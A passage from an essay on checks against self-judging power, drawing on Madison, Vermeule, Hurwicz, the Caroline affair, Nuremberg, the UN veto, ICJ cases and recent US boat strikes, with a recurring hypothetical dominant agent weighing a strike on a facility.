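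Madison turns from citizens to officials in *The Federalist 51* (1788), which Alexander Hamilton also claimed to have written. He wants the people who run each branch of government to have the legal means and the personal motives to resist the other branches. Madison expects a president who enjoys power to defend the presidency against Congress, and members of Congress to defend their own institution in the same way. He thinks these controls are necessary because the people who govern aren't angels. The states and the national government provide further protection because each can resist the other.

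The two essays describe complementary safeguards against an unjust majority. In a large republic, rival interests get in one another's way before such a majority can form. If one forms anyway, it still has to capture several branches of government whose members guard their own powers. Madison assumes that nearly everyone who decides a public question has a stake in it, and he tries to design a government in which none of them can decide it alone.

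Madison also considers a simpler solution, a ruler such as a hereditary king who doesn't depend on the majority and could protect minorities from it. This is close to a benevolent dominant agent. Madison calls it a "precarious security", because such a ruler may side with the unjust majority or turn against everybody. His argument requires only that nobody can count on such a ruler, though Kant would object even to a perfectly reliable one.

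### What rivalry requires

Suppose a state is considering the strike on the facility. Its air force would carry out the strike, its navy would run the blockade, and each service wants the mission and the budget that comes with it. The navy then has a good reason to look for errors in the air force's 5% estimate and to show, if it can, that the true figure is 4%. Neither service is impartial, but the government may well end up with a better estimate than a single honest analyst would have given it.

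Checks and balances work only if there are several centres of power, each able and motivated to hurt the others' plans. If the air force controls the intelligence files, the navy can't do much. If both services expect a frightening estimate to bring in more money, they may agree to call a 1% risk 5% even as they compete over who gets to act. The rivalry also does little for the people inside the facility, who belong to neither service and, unlike Madison's debtors and creditors, can't hope to elect anyone to represent them.

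Madison expected the legislature to dominate the other branches, so he wanted to split it into two chambers and strengthen the executive. He was wary of giving the president an absolute veto, because a president might be too timid to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in a crisis. Someone has to make these adjustments before any branch is strong enough to refuse them, so nobody can impose them on an agent that is already dominant.

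Madison thinks the strongest party would often accept such limits voluntarily. In the state of nature, even strong individuals are unsure of their position, so they submit to a government that protects the weak as well, and he expects powerful factions to reason the same way. This is a sensible prediction about factions that might lose the next election, but it doesn't apply to an agent that is confident of remaining the strongest.

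### Vermeule's case against the maxim

In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012), the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule calls the maxim that no one should judge their own case a "misleading half-truth". He lists many American officials who did so at the time. Legislators in many states drew their own districts, for example, and each Supreme Court justice ruled on requests to step aside for bias. He thinks the people who design institutions often have good reasons to allow this.

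Sometimes every possible judge has an interest. In *Martin v. Hunter's Lessee* (1816), the Supreme Court had to decide whether it could overrule state courts on questions of federal law. The states feared that federal judges would stretch federal power, including the power of their own courts. Justice Joseph Story replied that the final decision "must rest somewhere". Vermeule points out that leaving it with the state courts would have made them the judges of their own powers instead. If both options violate the maxim that no one should judge their own case, no one can use it to choose between them.

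In other cases an impartial judge is available, but using one would mean losing something else, such as expertise. *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) concerned a state medical board that investigated doctors, had charges brought against them and then ruled on the charges. Coke had objected to a similar combination of roles in *Bonham's Case*, but the Supreme Court allowed this one. It reasoned that a general ban on combining these roles would eliminate too many procedures that worked well in a complex government.

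Impartiality can also make an institution less independent. Congress sets its own members' pay, even though this looks like self-dealing. In Philadelphia, the framers worried that anyone else who set the pay would gain control over Congress. As Hamilton put it during the debate, "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid."

Checks can also make a government less ready to act. The president can pardon traitors without anyone's approval, although Edmund Randolph, a delegate to the Constitutional Convention, pointed out that the traitors might be the president's own accomplices. Hamilton defended the power, arguing that a well-timed offer of pardon can end a rebellion and that the chance may pass before a legislature can meet.

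Vermeule admits that nobody can measure these costs precisely, so he offers designers three rules of thumb:

- **Marginal gains.** Ask what one more precaution would add to the checks that already exist. The framers let Congress set its own pay partly because the voters would be watching. Roger Sherman even worried that members would pay themselves too little.
- **Compromise.** Some impartiality and some independence are usually better than all of one and none of the other. Congress still sets its own pay, but under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment a change takes effect only after an intervening election.
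- **Substitute protections.** There may be other ways to limit self-dealing than bringing in an outside judge. Each chamber of Congress can expel its own members, which a majority could use to get rid of its opponents, so Madison proposed that expulsion should require a two-thirds vote.

Vermeule also criticises Madison. He reads the two essays together as a proposal to offset one institution's bias with the equal and opposite bias of its rivals, which multiplies violations of the maxim instead of reducing them. He doesn't object to this approach in principle, but he thinks Madison fails to show that it works. Officials may pursue their own interests or their party's interests instead of defending their institution. Even if they defend it, nothing guarantees that the competition will produce fair laws or protect liberty.

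The complaint about motives has a lot of support. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers*, the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes challenged the textbook account of checks and balances, arguing that members of Congress mostly resist presidents of the other party (*Legal Paper Makes Waves*, The Law School Magazine). A contributor to The Constitutionalist, in *Separation of Powers?* (2021), regards this as a breakdown of the separation of powers, since members should protect Congress whoever is president. If one party controls both branches, Congress keeps the legal means to resist but loses much of the motive. Elinson (2023), in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, replies that this picture neglects conflicts within parties. That is some comfort, but it means the strength of the check depends on how divided the ruling party is.

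### Whether Vermeule's argument excuses a dominant agent

A dominant agent that struck the facility could make all of these arguments. The facility's owners have as much at stake as the agent does, so there may be no impartial judge. The agent has the best information. A reviewer with power over the agent might end up controlling it, and 10,000 people might die while the agent waited for permission.

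Delay is a good argument against *prior authorisation*, which requires the agent to get someone else's permission before using force, but it is irrelevant to *later review*, in which someone else examines the force afterwards. The argument from expertise is also weaker than the agent needs. *Withrow* reached the Supreme Court because a doctor could challenge the expert board in court, but nobody can bring a dominant agent before a court that binds it.

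The argument from independence also doesn't apply to a dominant agent. Congress needs independence so that it can resist the president, and the public benefits because each restrains the other. A dominant agent has no stronger rival to resist, so making it more independent would only remove whatever influence other people still had over it.

Story's argument is harder to answer, because somebody does have to make the final decision. But an institution can make the final decision on one kind of question and still depend on others for nearly everything else. Presidents and senators, for example, choose the Supreme Court's members, and Vermeule cites a large body of evidence that the Court follows election results after a delay. A dominant agent makes the final decision on every question, and no one else chooses who runs it.

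Vermeule's rules of thumb are even less help to the agent, because they assume that other checks already exist. He expects each extra precaution to add less than the one before. If each check catches half of the abuses that got past the earlier ones, then out of 100 abuses the first check stops 50 and the fifth stops about 3. Vermeule can reasonably doubt whether the fifth is worth having, but a dominant agent doesn't have the first. It has no substitute protections either. When Randolph worried about corrupt pardons, James Wilson answered that a guilty president could still be impeached and prosecuted, but nobody can impeach a dominant agent.

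Vermeule's argument means that critics of the agent can't just recite the maxim, but have to name a judge who would do better. If the only candidate is a court that the facility's owners control, the agent has a fair complaint.

In May 2017 President Trump fired James Comey, the director of the FBI, which was investigating Trump's ties to Russia. Vermeule pointed out that an innocent president might also have wanted to end the investigation. *Trump's Innocence and the Rule of Law* (2017), a reply on the legal blog Take Care, accepted this but held that firing Comey for that reason would still be wrong, because people who judge themselves may be mistaken, the power to do so may corrupt them, and others will find the result hard to believe. The reply added that Vermeule's own theory probably condemns such a firing too. Even an innocent and entirely honest official faces the problem of not being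 believed, so a dominant agent that refuses outside review loses its best chance of showing that the 5% estimate was right.

### Who guards the guardians

Long before Hobbes warned of an endless chain of judges, the Roman poet Juvenal raised a similar problem when he asked who would guard the guards that husbands set over their wives. In Plato's *Republic*, however, the character Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

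The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up the question in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). If every guard needs a new guard, we run out of guards. Hurwicz answers that guards can watch each other in a circle. The first guards the treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first watches the third. This works if being watched makes a guard honest. Elections can create a similar circle, in which the police restrain citizens, supervisors restrain the police, and citizens can vote the supervisors out.

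Hurwicz's argument doesn't require the guards to be virtuous. He describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own supervisors. Higher judicial officials eventually ran a sting operation and had the corrupt members arrested, which helped the officials' careers. But he also thinks some people are honest by conviction and have enough power or standing to make others behave. He calls them "intervenors" and suggests that good societies try to make such people judges and rulers.

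This answers Hobbes's regress well but is less reassuring about collusion. Three guards in a circle can agree to split the treasure, much as the agency and its supervisors split the bribes. The circle also works only if each guard can stop the next one. If the first guard can beat the other two together, they can only watch the theft. We can then only hope that the strongest guard is an intervenor, which is what Glaucon assumed.

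### When the threat of punishment deters abuse

Hurwicz regards enforcement as successful when breaking the rules is less attractive than keeping them. A simple model shows how much this depends on other people's strength. Suppose an agent has one chance to abuse its power and would gain *g* by doing so. With probability *q*, others then punish it, and it loses *L* in every later period. The agent gives the next period a weight of *δ* compared with the present, where *δ* is between 0 and 1, and a higher number means more patience. A loss of *L* in the next period counts as *δL* today, a loss in the period after that counts as *δ²L*, and so on. The whole series adds up to *δL*/(1 − *δ*). The agent is therefore better off behaving itself when

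*g* ≤ *qδL*/(1 − *δ*).

If the abuse is worth 10, the punishment takes 2 from the agent per period and *δ* is 0.9, the agent loses 18 in total when punished. The chance of punishment must then be at least 10/18, or about 0.56, to deter the agent. If the chance is lower, only a more patient agent holds back. The last column below treats each period as a year.

| Chance of punishment (*q*) | Patience needed (*δ*) | Weight that agent gives to a loss 50 years away |
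|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.952 | 9% |
| 0.10 | 0.980 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 0.998 | 90% |
| 0 | no value is enough | – |

As long as the chance of punishment is above zero, a patient enough agent will still behave. But if the chance is only 1%, the agent has to care about the distant future almost as much as about today, and few rulers do. A fully dominant agent has no chance of being punished, so its expected punishment is zero however patient it is.

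To punish an abuse, others have to discover it, agree to act and then win. If the chances of these are 90%, 80% and 80%, the chance of punishment, *q*, is about 0.58, which is just enough in the example. Agreement is often difficult. Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) models the policing of officials as a coordination problem that citizens find hard to solve without some central direction. But because the three chances multiply, better detection and coordination would not deter the agent at all if nobody could win.

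The threat of punishment also weakens when there is little time left to carry it out. Vermeule mentions local tennis tournaments that can't afford referees in the early rounds, so each player calls the balls that land on their own side. A player who cheats can expect the opponent to cheat back, which keeps the calls roughly fair for a while. As the match goes on, there is less time left to retaliate, and the calls get worse.

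The model leaves out conscience, reputation and the opinion of peers, any of which might restrain an agent that nobody can punish. It also treats the chance of punishment as fixed, when the most tempting abuses are often the ones that reduce it. A ruler who closes a court, for example, also makes later abuses safer. Svolik studies this problem in dictatorships in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*. A dictator can use the office to take power from the ruling coalition, and the coalition may threaten a coup to prevent it. The coalition has to resist while it can still win, which means acting before anyone can be sure how far the dictator means to go.

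### Why powerful rulers sometimes accept checks

Powerful people often obey rules that stand in their way. *Parchment and Politics*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, examines the puzzle of why a popular president would put up with constitutional limits. One answer is that most rulers need other people more than they appear to.

*The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, by the political scientists Boix and Svolik (2009), models a dictatorship in which the ruler shares power with allies, who can punish the ruler only by rebelling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government needs the backing of 60% of the power in the country. A ruler who holds 35% must recruit allies with another 25%. The 65% held by others is enough to support a government without the ruler, so the allies can threaten to switch sides. If the ruler's share rises to 45%, the others can no longer form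 a government without the ruler, but the ruler still needs some of them. Above 60%, the ruler can govern alone.

Councils and legislatures help the allies see what the ruler is doing, but Boix and Svolik argue that this stabilises power-sharing only while the threat of rebellion is credible. When power shifts markedly towards the ruler, they expect the institutions to collapse. They tested this with data on legislatures in dictatorships, using a country's reliance on a narrow range of exports and the end of the Cold War as signs that the balance had shifted. Both affected whether legislatures existed in the way the model predicts. This evidence is indirect, since neither sign measures how well the allies would do in a rebellion. In *Accessing the State*, Meng reaches the compatible conclusion that institutions constrain dictators only when they give other members of the elite enough access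 to the state to become potential challengers.

Rulers also need officials to carry out their orders. In Dragu and Polborn's model, officials fear punishment for illegal acts once the ruler loses power, so they are slow to carry out illegal orders. The ruler may then prefer a legal policy that they will carry out properly. This check disappears if the officials think the ruler will never lose power, or if the ruler doesn't need them.

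A ruler may even gain by creating a check. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), the economist Roger Myerson considers a leader who needs captains to win battles and promises to pay them afterwards. After winning, the leader is tempted to cheat some of them. If captains deal with the leader separately, only those who have lost their pay will desert. Everyone can foresee this, so the leader's promise isn't credible enough to recruit a large force. Myerson's solution is a court where the captains meet and hear one another's complaints. If the leader cheats one captain, all may withdraw their support. The court makes the leader easier to bring down but allows him to raise a bigger army. The English Crown made a similar bargain with its lenders, according to the Niskanen Center's *The Paradox of Power*. Accepting limits on its own power made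 repayment more certain, so the Crown could borrow far more, at lower cost, to fight its wars.

This gives an ambitious agent a selfish reason to accept an external check before it becomes dominant. But the check protects the people whose help the agent needs, and not necessarily anyone else. Myerson's captains would punish a leader for withholding their pay, but might not care about 100 deaths at a facility abroad. The captains also matter to the leader only because new challengers keep arriving. A leader who expected no more challengers would no longer need an army, and so would lose this reason for keeping the court.

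## States that judge their own wars, from 1837 to today

Myerson's captains can judge their leader because the leader needs them. Until the twentieth century, no comparable court could judge a state that went to war, and many lawyers thought there shouldn't be one.

### Vattel and the *Caroline*

The Swiss diplomat Emer de Vattel gave the classic account in *The Law of Nations* (1758), which governments used as a handbook for generations. He argued that nations are free and equal, so each must decide for itself what justice requires, and a nation that judged another would infringe its liberty. Vattel thought that at most one side in a war could be right. But since the two sides have no common judge, he wanted other nations to treat both as fighting lawfully whenever the case was open to doubt, which left the side in the wrong to answer only to its conscience.

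He argued on practical grounds that wars would be crueller and harder to end if each side treated the other's soldiers as criminals. He also allowed nations to unite against one that openly trampled on justice. This exception is little use against a nation stronger than all the others, and a government with a half-plausible excuse can always claim its case is doubtful. In the facility case, the agent's strike and the owners' attack on its planes would both count as lawful.

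A dispute on the Canadian border produced a stricter standard. In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Upper Canada were holding an island in the Niagara River with the help of American sympathisers, and an American steamboat, the *Caroline*, was bringing them men and supplies. On the night of 29 December, a British force crossed the river, boarded the boat at its mooring in New York State, set it on fire and let it drift towards Niagara Falls. At least one American, Amos Durfee, died. Britain called the raid self-defence. The quarrel became dangerous in 1840, when New York arrested a Canadian deputy sheriff, Alexander McLeod, for Durfee's murder.

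Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied to the British in 1841 with a test. They had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that their men had then done nothing unreasonable or excessive. For the *Caroline*, Webster wrote, this meant proving that a warning would have been useless, that the men could not have waited for daylight, and that seizing and holding the boat would not have been enough.

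The strike on the facility would fail Webster's test because a 5% chance of disaster at some unknown date is not an instant necessity, and the blockade leaves a choice of means.

Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, accepted Webster's test in 1842, argued that Britain had met it, and regretted that nobody had apologised at the time. Webster was not persuaded about the facts but let the matter drop. The two governments agreed on the standard, disagreed about how it applied, and settled the dispute without a judge. A New York jury had made this easier by acquitting McLeod. Each country could also do the other serious harm, which gave both a reason to offer explanations.

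Webster's test did little to restrain states at first, because they could still lawfully go to war. According to Forcese's *Banning War*, self-defence was then only a political excuse for smaller uses of force. Self-defence began to matter in law in the 1920s, when states started to give up the right to make war.

### The right that states kept in 1928

In the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, states renounced war "as an instrument of national policy". The treaty doesn't mention self-defence, which governments addressed in diplomatic notes. *The Defence Response to the ‘Crimes Against Peace’ Charge*, by the legal historian Kirsten Sellars, describes how much freedom to use force they reserved. Frank Kellogg, the US Secretary of State, declared that every nation remained free to defend its territory and that "it alone is competent to decide" whether this required war. He let other governments know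 that American self-defence also covered Latin America. Britain excluded "certain regions of the world" without naming them, but an internal Foreign Office memorandum listed Egypt, Iraq, Persia, Afghanistan and much of Arabia.

The jurist Clyde Eagleton complained that such exceptions to the pact "destroy its whole meaning". If we take Kellogg literally, Eagleton was right. States had agreed not to go to war except in self-defence, but each kept the power to determine the facts and apply that standard to itself. Kellogg did expect others to form an opinion, and wrote in his note that the world would applaud a nation with a good case. But the pact contained no sanctions, so if one state broke it, the others were only free to fight that state.

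### Germany's claim at Nuremberg

After the Second World War, German leaders on trial at Nuremberg relied on what Kellogg had said. One of the charges concerned the invasion of Norway in April 1940. As Forcese recounts in *Remembering the Caroline*, the defendants argued that Germany had to invade to stop the Allies from occupying Norway first, and that Germany alone could decide whether its conduct met the pact's standards. Hermann Jahrreiss, who represented General Alfred Jodl, told the court that every state is "sole judge" of whether it is fighting in self-defence.

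Germany's story about Norway had some basis. The Allies did have plans to land there, and British ships had laid mines in Norwegian waters the day before the invasion. But the judges applied Webster's test and concluded from Germany's own records that its planners had at most wanted to prevent an Allied occupation at some later date, and had not been reacting to an imminent landing.

The judges also rejected the claim that Germany's decision was final. In a passage reproduced in Opinio Juris' *Quote of the Day*, they held that a claim of self-defence must be "subject to investigation and adjudication" if anyone is ever to enforce international law. This is hard to reconcile with what Kellogg had said in 1928, but it is a very good argument against self-certification. If a government's own finding settled the matter, the ban on aggressive war would apply only to governments that admitted to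 aggression, which governments hardly ever do.

The obvious reply is that the victors were judges in their own case. The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union had written the tribunal's charter, and they supplied both its prosecutors and its judges. Defence lawyers protested in a joint motion on the eve of the trial, which the tribunal rejected. Their complaint resembles Coke's objection to the College of Physicians. The presence of two Soviet judges was especially awkward, because the Soviet Union had invaded Poland and Finland in 1939 and nobody put its leaders on trial.

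This is a strong objection to the way the Allies set up the tribunal, but a weaker one to its verdict on Norway, because anyone can read the German documents. The judges also showed some independence. They acquitted three of the 22 defendants and refused to base Admiral Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the law of submarine warfare after hearing that the British and American navies had fought in much the same way.

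Still, the judges stated a principle for all states but could apply it only to a defeated one. Germany did not have to answer for its 1940 invasion of Norway until 1945, when its defeat made a trial possible.

### A permanent judge with a veto

The victors then tried to create a permanent arrangement through the United Nations Charter of 1945. It allows a state to use force against another only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the authority of the UN Security Council. Article 51 lets an attacked state fight back without asking permission. The state must immediately report its actions to the Council, and it may continue until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

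So the state judges first, and the Council can review its judgement. This arrangement sensibly answers the argument from delay, since a state under attack doesn't have to wait for permission. It also gives outsiders a dated, public statement of what the state believed, which they can later compare with the evidence.

The weakness is that a permanent member of the Council can veto enforcement against itself. The Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under Article 27(3), a decision on anything except procedure needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can block it by voting against. The drafters included a version of the old maxim in the same paragraph by requiring a party to a dispute to abstain, but only from decisions about peaceful settlement, such as a recommendation to negotiate. An accused member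 may still vote on sanctions or military action against it.

In 2022 Russia relied on both articles within two days. On 24 February it reported its invasion of Ukraine to the Council as self-defence under Article 51. On 25 February it vetoed a resolution deploring the invasion, for which eleven members had voted. (Likewise, no resolution against the 2003 invasion of Iraq could have passed without American and British consent.)

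Smaller states objected to the veto at the founding conference in San Francisco. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have torn up the Charter, and he ripped up his copy. Besides this threat, the great powers had a serious argument. Nobody can force a great power to stop fighting without a great war, so an organisation that promised to try would have to break its promise or start that war.

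That seems right about enforcement, but it is a much worse reason for letting a great power block a finding against itself, because declaring an invasion unlawful doesn't require anyone to fight a war. Under Article 27(3), a permanent member's negative vote can block both the finding and its enforcement. No state today is dominant in the full sense, because none could defeat all the others together, but a permanent member with nuclear weapons comes close to being dominant over a country like Nicaragua.

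### Nicaragua and the oil platforms

No state has a veto in the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. However, the court can hear a case only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction, either in general or through a particular treaty.

In April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for mining its harbours and arming the contras, rebels fighting its left-wing government. The US answered that it was defending El Salvador, whose rebels were getting weapons from Nicaragua. It also argued that a court was the wrong body to judge a claim of self-defence in a continuing conflict. When the judges decided they could hear the case, the US stopped taking part, and in 1985 it withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction.

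The court gave judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States* in June 1986 and rejected the US claim of self-defence by twelve votes to three. The majority held that giving weapons to rebels did not amount to an armed attack, so it did not entitle El Salvador or its allies to respond with force. They also found that the US activities could not have been needed to stop the rebels' main offensive in El Salvador, which began in January 1981, because the government had beaten it back months before those activities started. The judges also counted it against the US that it had not sent the Security Council a report under Article 51, since a missing report may suggest that a state didn't think it was defending itself.

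Because the US had withdrawn from the case, the court had to find the facts without its help. Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, wrote a very long dissent and thought his colleagues had badly understated Nicaragua's part in the fighting in El Salvador. The complaint that the court lacked information had some substance in this case, although any state that boycotts a court can make it afterwards.

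The court ordered the US to stop and to pay reparations. The US did neither, and Congress approved another $100 million for the contras that year. Nicaragua took the judgment to the Security Council, which has the power to enforce the court's rulings, and in October 1986 the US vetoed a resolution calling for compliance. Eleven members voted for it and three abstained. The General Assembly, where every state has one vote, then called for compliance by 94 votes to 3, but it cannot compel anyone. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, friendlier to Washington, dropped the claim for compensation.

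The US did argue its case in *Oil Platforms*, which Iran brought. In 1987 a missile hit an American-flagged tanker in the Persian Gulf, and in 1988 a mine damaged an American warship. After each incident the US Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms, which the US said Iran was using for military purposes. A 1955 friendship treaty allowed either country to take measures "necessary to protect its essential security interests". The US argued that judges should allow a government some discretion in deciding, in good faith, what was necessary.

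In 2003 the court refused, holding that the requirement of necessity in self-defence is "strict and objective" and leaves no room for discretion. It then noted that before the attacks, American officials had repeatedly complained to Iran about mines, but there was no sign that they had complained about military activity on the platforms. The judges took this as evidence that the US had not regarded attacking the platforms as necessary. This method is useful to outsiders who can't see a government's internal deliberations, because it relies on what officials did before they had an attack to justify.

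Under the ruling, a government might not have to be right about every fact, because a judge could ask what a reasonable government would have believed on the evidence it had. But the judge, not the government, has to answer that question.

Iran won nothing from the case because the treaty protected commerce between the two countries, and the court found that the platforms were not contributing to that commerce at the time. Some were not operating, and an American embargo had stopped oil imports from the others.

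Nobody enforced the court's judgment in *Nicaragua*, or its order of March 2022 that Russia suspend its invasion of Ukraine, which Russia ignored. People often take the lack of enforcement as the lesson of all these cases, but in *Oil Platforms* the court ordered nothing that anyone could have enforced. They also overlook that the court could judge the US only because the US had consented, in 1946 and again in its 1955 friendship treaty with Iran. A state strong enough to ignore a judgment can usually also avoid being judged again. The US withdrew its 1946 consent during the Nicaragua case, and in 2018, after Iran had sued under the treaty again, it announced that it was ending the treaty.

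### Counting civilian deaths in Iraq

Even a willing judge needs facts, and the side doing the bombing usually controls most of them. By late 2017 the US-led coalition against the Islamic State had carried out more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq. It acknowledged that 89 of these, about one in 157, had killed civilians.

Two journalists, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal, checked this on the ground for *The Uncounted* (2017), an investigation in the *New York Times Magazine*. Over 18 months they visited nearly 150 bombed sites in northern Iraq. They based their estimate on three areas that the Islamic State had recently controlled, including a district of Mosul. In each area they tried to find every air strike instead of starting from complaints, and they found 103 in total. They interviewed survivors, witnesses and local officials, examined bomb fragments, compared satellite images, and gave the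 coalition the coordinates to check against its records.

About one strike in five had killed at least one civilian. This was 31 times the official rate.

| | Air strikes | Strikes that killed civilians | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition's count, all of Iraq | over 14,000 | 89 | 0.6% |
| Khan and Gopal's count, three areas | 103 | about 20 | about 20% |

The comparison has limits. Khan and Gopal did not pick the three areas at random, and many civilians lived in them. Strikes on empty roads or isolated fighting positions presumably killed fewer. Witnesses can be mistaken or lie, and it can be hard to tell a coalition bomb from an Iraqi one. Even with a random sample of 103 strikes, the true rate could be anywhere between roughly 12% and 28% because of chance.

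But these problems would have to be enormous for the official figure to be right. Even if the rate across Iraq were a tenth of what Khan and Gopal found, it would still be three times the coalition's. Their sample also left out west Mosul, where some of the heaviest bombing took place.

The coalition could have produced its figure without lying, because its staff relied largely on strike logs and aerial video, which doesn't show who is under a roof. In September 2015 the coalition published a video of what it called the destruction of a car-bomb factory near Mosul. The buildings were the homes of Basim Razzo and his brother. The strike killed the brother, Razzo's wife and daughter, and a nephew. This is like the agent in the invented facility striking a building where the risk was zero and reporting a success.

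Errors of this kind also affect later decisions. A commander who believes one strike in 157 kills civilians will judge many more strikes proportionate than a commander who believes one in five does.

### American strikes on boats since 2025

On 2 September 2025 the US military attacked a speedboat in the Caribbean and killed all eleven people on board, saying they were drug traffickers. It has kept attacking boats there and in the eastern Pacific, and killed two more people on 5 December 2026. Inquisitr's *US military strike kills 2 aboard alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026) reports that Southern Command, the US headquarters for the region, said "confirmed intelligence" had shown that the boat was trafficking drugs, but gave no evidence. The Associated Press puts the total death toll at 248 or more. *US Boat Strike Kills Six After Month-Long Pause* reports that the Washington Office on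 Latin America (WOLA), an advocacy group, had already counted 249 deaths by the end of November, including 23 people who survived the strikes but were not recovered from the sea.

The written legal justification is a secret memo dated 5 September 2025, three days after the first strike. It came from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the president and government agencies on the law. Ryan Watzel (2026), who works there, told a federal court in *Declaration of Ryan Watzel* that a deputy head of the office signed the memo at the request of White House lawyers. According to Watzel, the office had already given the advice at a meeting several weeks earlier, before the president decided. The staff of the National Security Council and other parts of the executive branch supplied the facts in the memo.

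The president's lawyers also had little freedom to disagree. Under an executive order of February 2025, the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general bind everyone who works in the executive branch. *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels* (2026), a law journal's report, points out that this makes the president's findings that the US is under armed attack and in an armed conflict conclusive within that branch. Isacson and Walsh (2026) write in *Killing Spree*, a report for WOLA, that the senior military lawyer at Southern Command reportedly objected before the strikes began and that more senior officials overruled him.

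The government has told Congress and the UN Security Council that it is acting in self-defence. It has designated certain drug cartels as terrorist organisations, and it argues that their trafficking amounts to an armed attack on the United States and that it is in an armed conflict with them. That would allow the military to kill the cartels' fighters on sight. Sources told The Intercept (2025) that the memo treats the drugs as lawful targets because selling them pays for the cartels' war. Officials also said that the memo's purpose was to protect military personnel from prosecution.

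The law journal's report objects mainly that drug smuggling, however deadly, isn't the kind of military force that normally counts as an armed attack, and that even if it were, the US could have stopped the boats with less force. The government has also told Congress that the strikes are not "hostilities", and that the president therefore doesn't need its approval to continue them beyond 60 days. "Hostilities" and "armed conflict" come from different bodies of law, though an armed conflict without hostilities sounds contradictory. The Obama administration made a similar argument about bombing Libya in 2011.

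Necessity looks like the weakest part of the case. The US Coast Guard has long stopped suspected smugglers by hailing them, firing warning shots and, if necessary, shooting out the engine. Two former officers quoted by Isacson and Walsh say it has stopped more than 1,000 boats this way without deliberately killing anyone. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, replied that this "doesn't work", because the cartels budget for losing 2% of their cargo. Like the agent that insists on ending the whole risk from the facility, Rubio has chosen an aim that the gentler option can't achieve. The Coast Guard can usually stop a particular boat, but seizing boats may not be enough to frighten traffickers out of the business.

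But then the strikes have to work, and Isacson and Walsh found that they had little or no effect on the supply of cocaine. Isacson and Walsh are campaigning against the strikes, so readers may want the government's figures too, but Southern Command told the Defense Department's inspector general that it could not publicly release its measures of success.

The government also controls the facts about individual boats. One in five boats that the Coast Guard stopped on suspicion during 13 months of ordinary operations in 2024 and 2025 had no contraband, according to a letter that Isacson and Walsh cite. By mid-July 2026 the military had struck 67 boats and killed 221 people. If its intelligence were as good as the Coast Guard's, about 13 of those boats, with perhaps 44 people on them, would have had no drugs on board. The military may have better intelligence for lethal strikes, but it hasn't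 shown this. Senator Tim Kaine revealed in June that evidence of drugs on board was not among the three secret criteria for choosing targets.

US forces have rescued three survivors and sent them all to other countries, and none has faced charges. Representative Adam Smith said that he had told military briefers, "you need less evidence to kill somebody than you do to hold them." Turse's *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official admitted in June 2026 that one strike may have killed victims of human trafficking. In August, after reviewing classified information, Kaine wrote to the White House that the strikes had probably killed people with no part in the drug trade, according to CP24's *‘They are murder victims’* (2026). ABC News' *Kaine says US boat strikes likely killed people 'not involved in narcotrafficking'* (2026)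 reports that he also thought the military had gone beyond the president's orders, which would mean that the strikes failed even the standard the president had set.

The first strike left two men clinging to the wreckage, and a second attack killed them about 45 minutes later. Executive Functions' *A Dishonorable Strike* argues that, if the press accounts are roughly right, the Pentagon's own manual on the law of war forbade the second attack. That objection holds even if the US is at war with the cartels.

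### Who can review the strikes

Congress has the most power to stop the strikes. It can forbid them or refuse to pay for them. Bert (2026), a retired Coast Guard admiral, argues in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* that Congress should use the annual defence bill to do so. So far it has chosen not to. The Senate rejected a resolution to end the campaign by 51 votes to 48 in October 2025, and the House rejected another that December. Both votes followed party lines almost exactly, much as Levinson and Pildes would have predicted.

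Members of Congress have also had trouble getting information. The administration let members and their staff read the memo in November 2025, according to the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*, the civil liberties group's page on its lawsuit to make the memo public. Senator Adam Schiff called it "broad enough to authorize just about anything". Yet in July 2026 Senator Chris Coons, a senior member of the committees on foreign relations and defence spending, was still asking why the Justice Department would not give him the memo, even in a classified setting. According to a letter to the court from the ACLU (2026), Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, replied that the head of the Office of Legal Counsel had repeatedly been available to explain it, and called this "extraordinarily transparent".

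Watzel defends the secrecy by arguing that officials need candid advice. If they expected publication, they might hold back facts, ask for advice only orally or not ask at all. This is a good reason to protect advice that a president is free to reject, and the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) accordingly argues that the memo doesn't bind him. But the argument is much weaker if soldiers are treating the memo as the rule for whom they may kill.

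Paul Engelmayer, the federal judge in the case, thought they were. On 30 September 2026 he found that the Defense Department had treated the memo as its "effective law and policy governing the boat strikes", according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026). He rejected two of the government's grounds for secrecy, the privileges for internal deliberations and for communications between lawyers and clients, but left open a third, which protects advice to the president. ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026) reports that he ordered the government to show him the memo and to account for everyone who had seen it. The government asked him to reconsider, and he ruled on that request on 27 October. On 10 November the government filed a second declaration by Watzel, and the court issued an order about it a week later.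 The ACLU's page lists no release of the memo.

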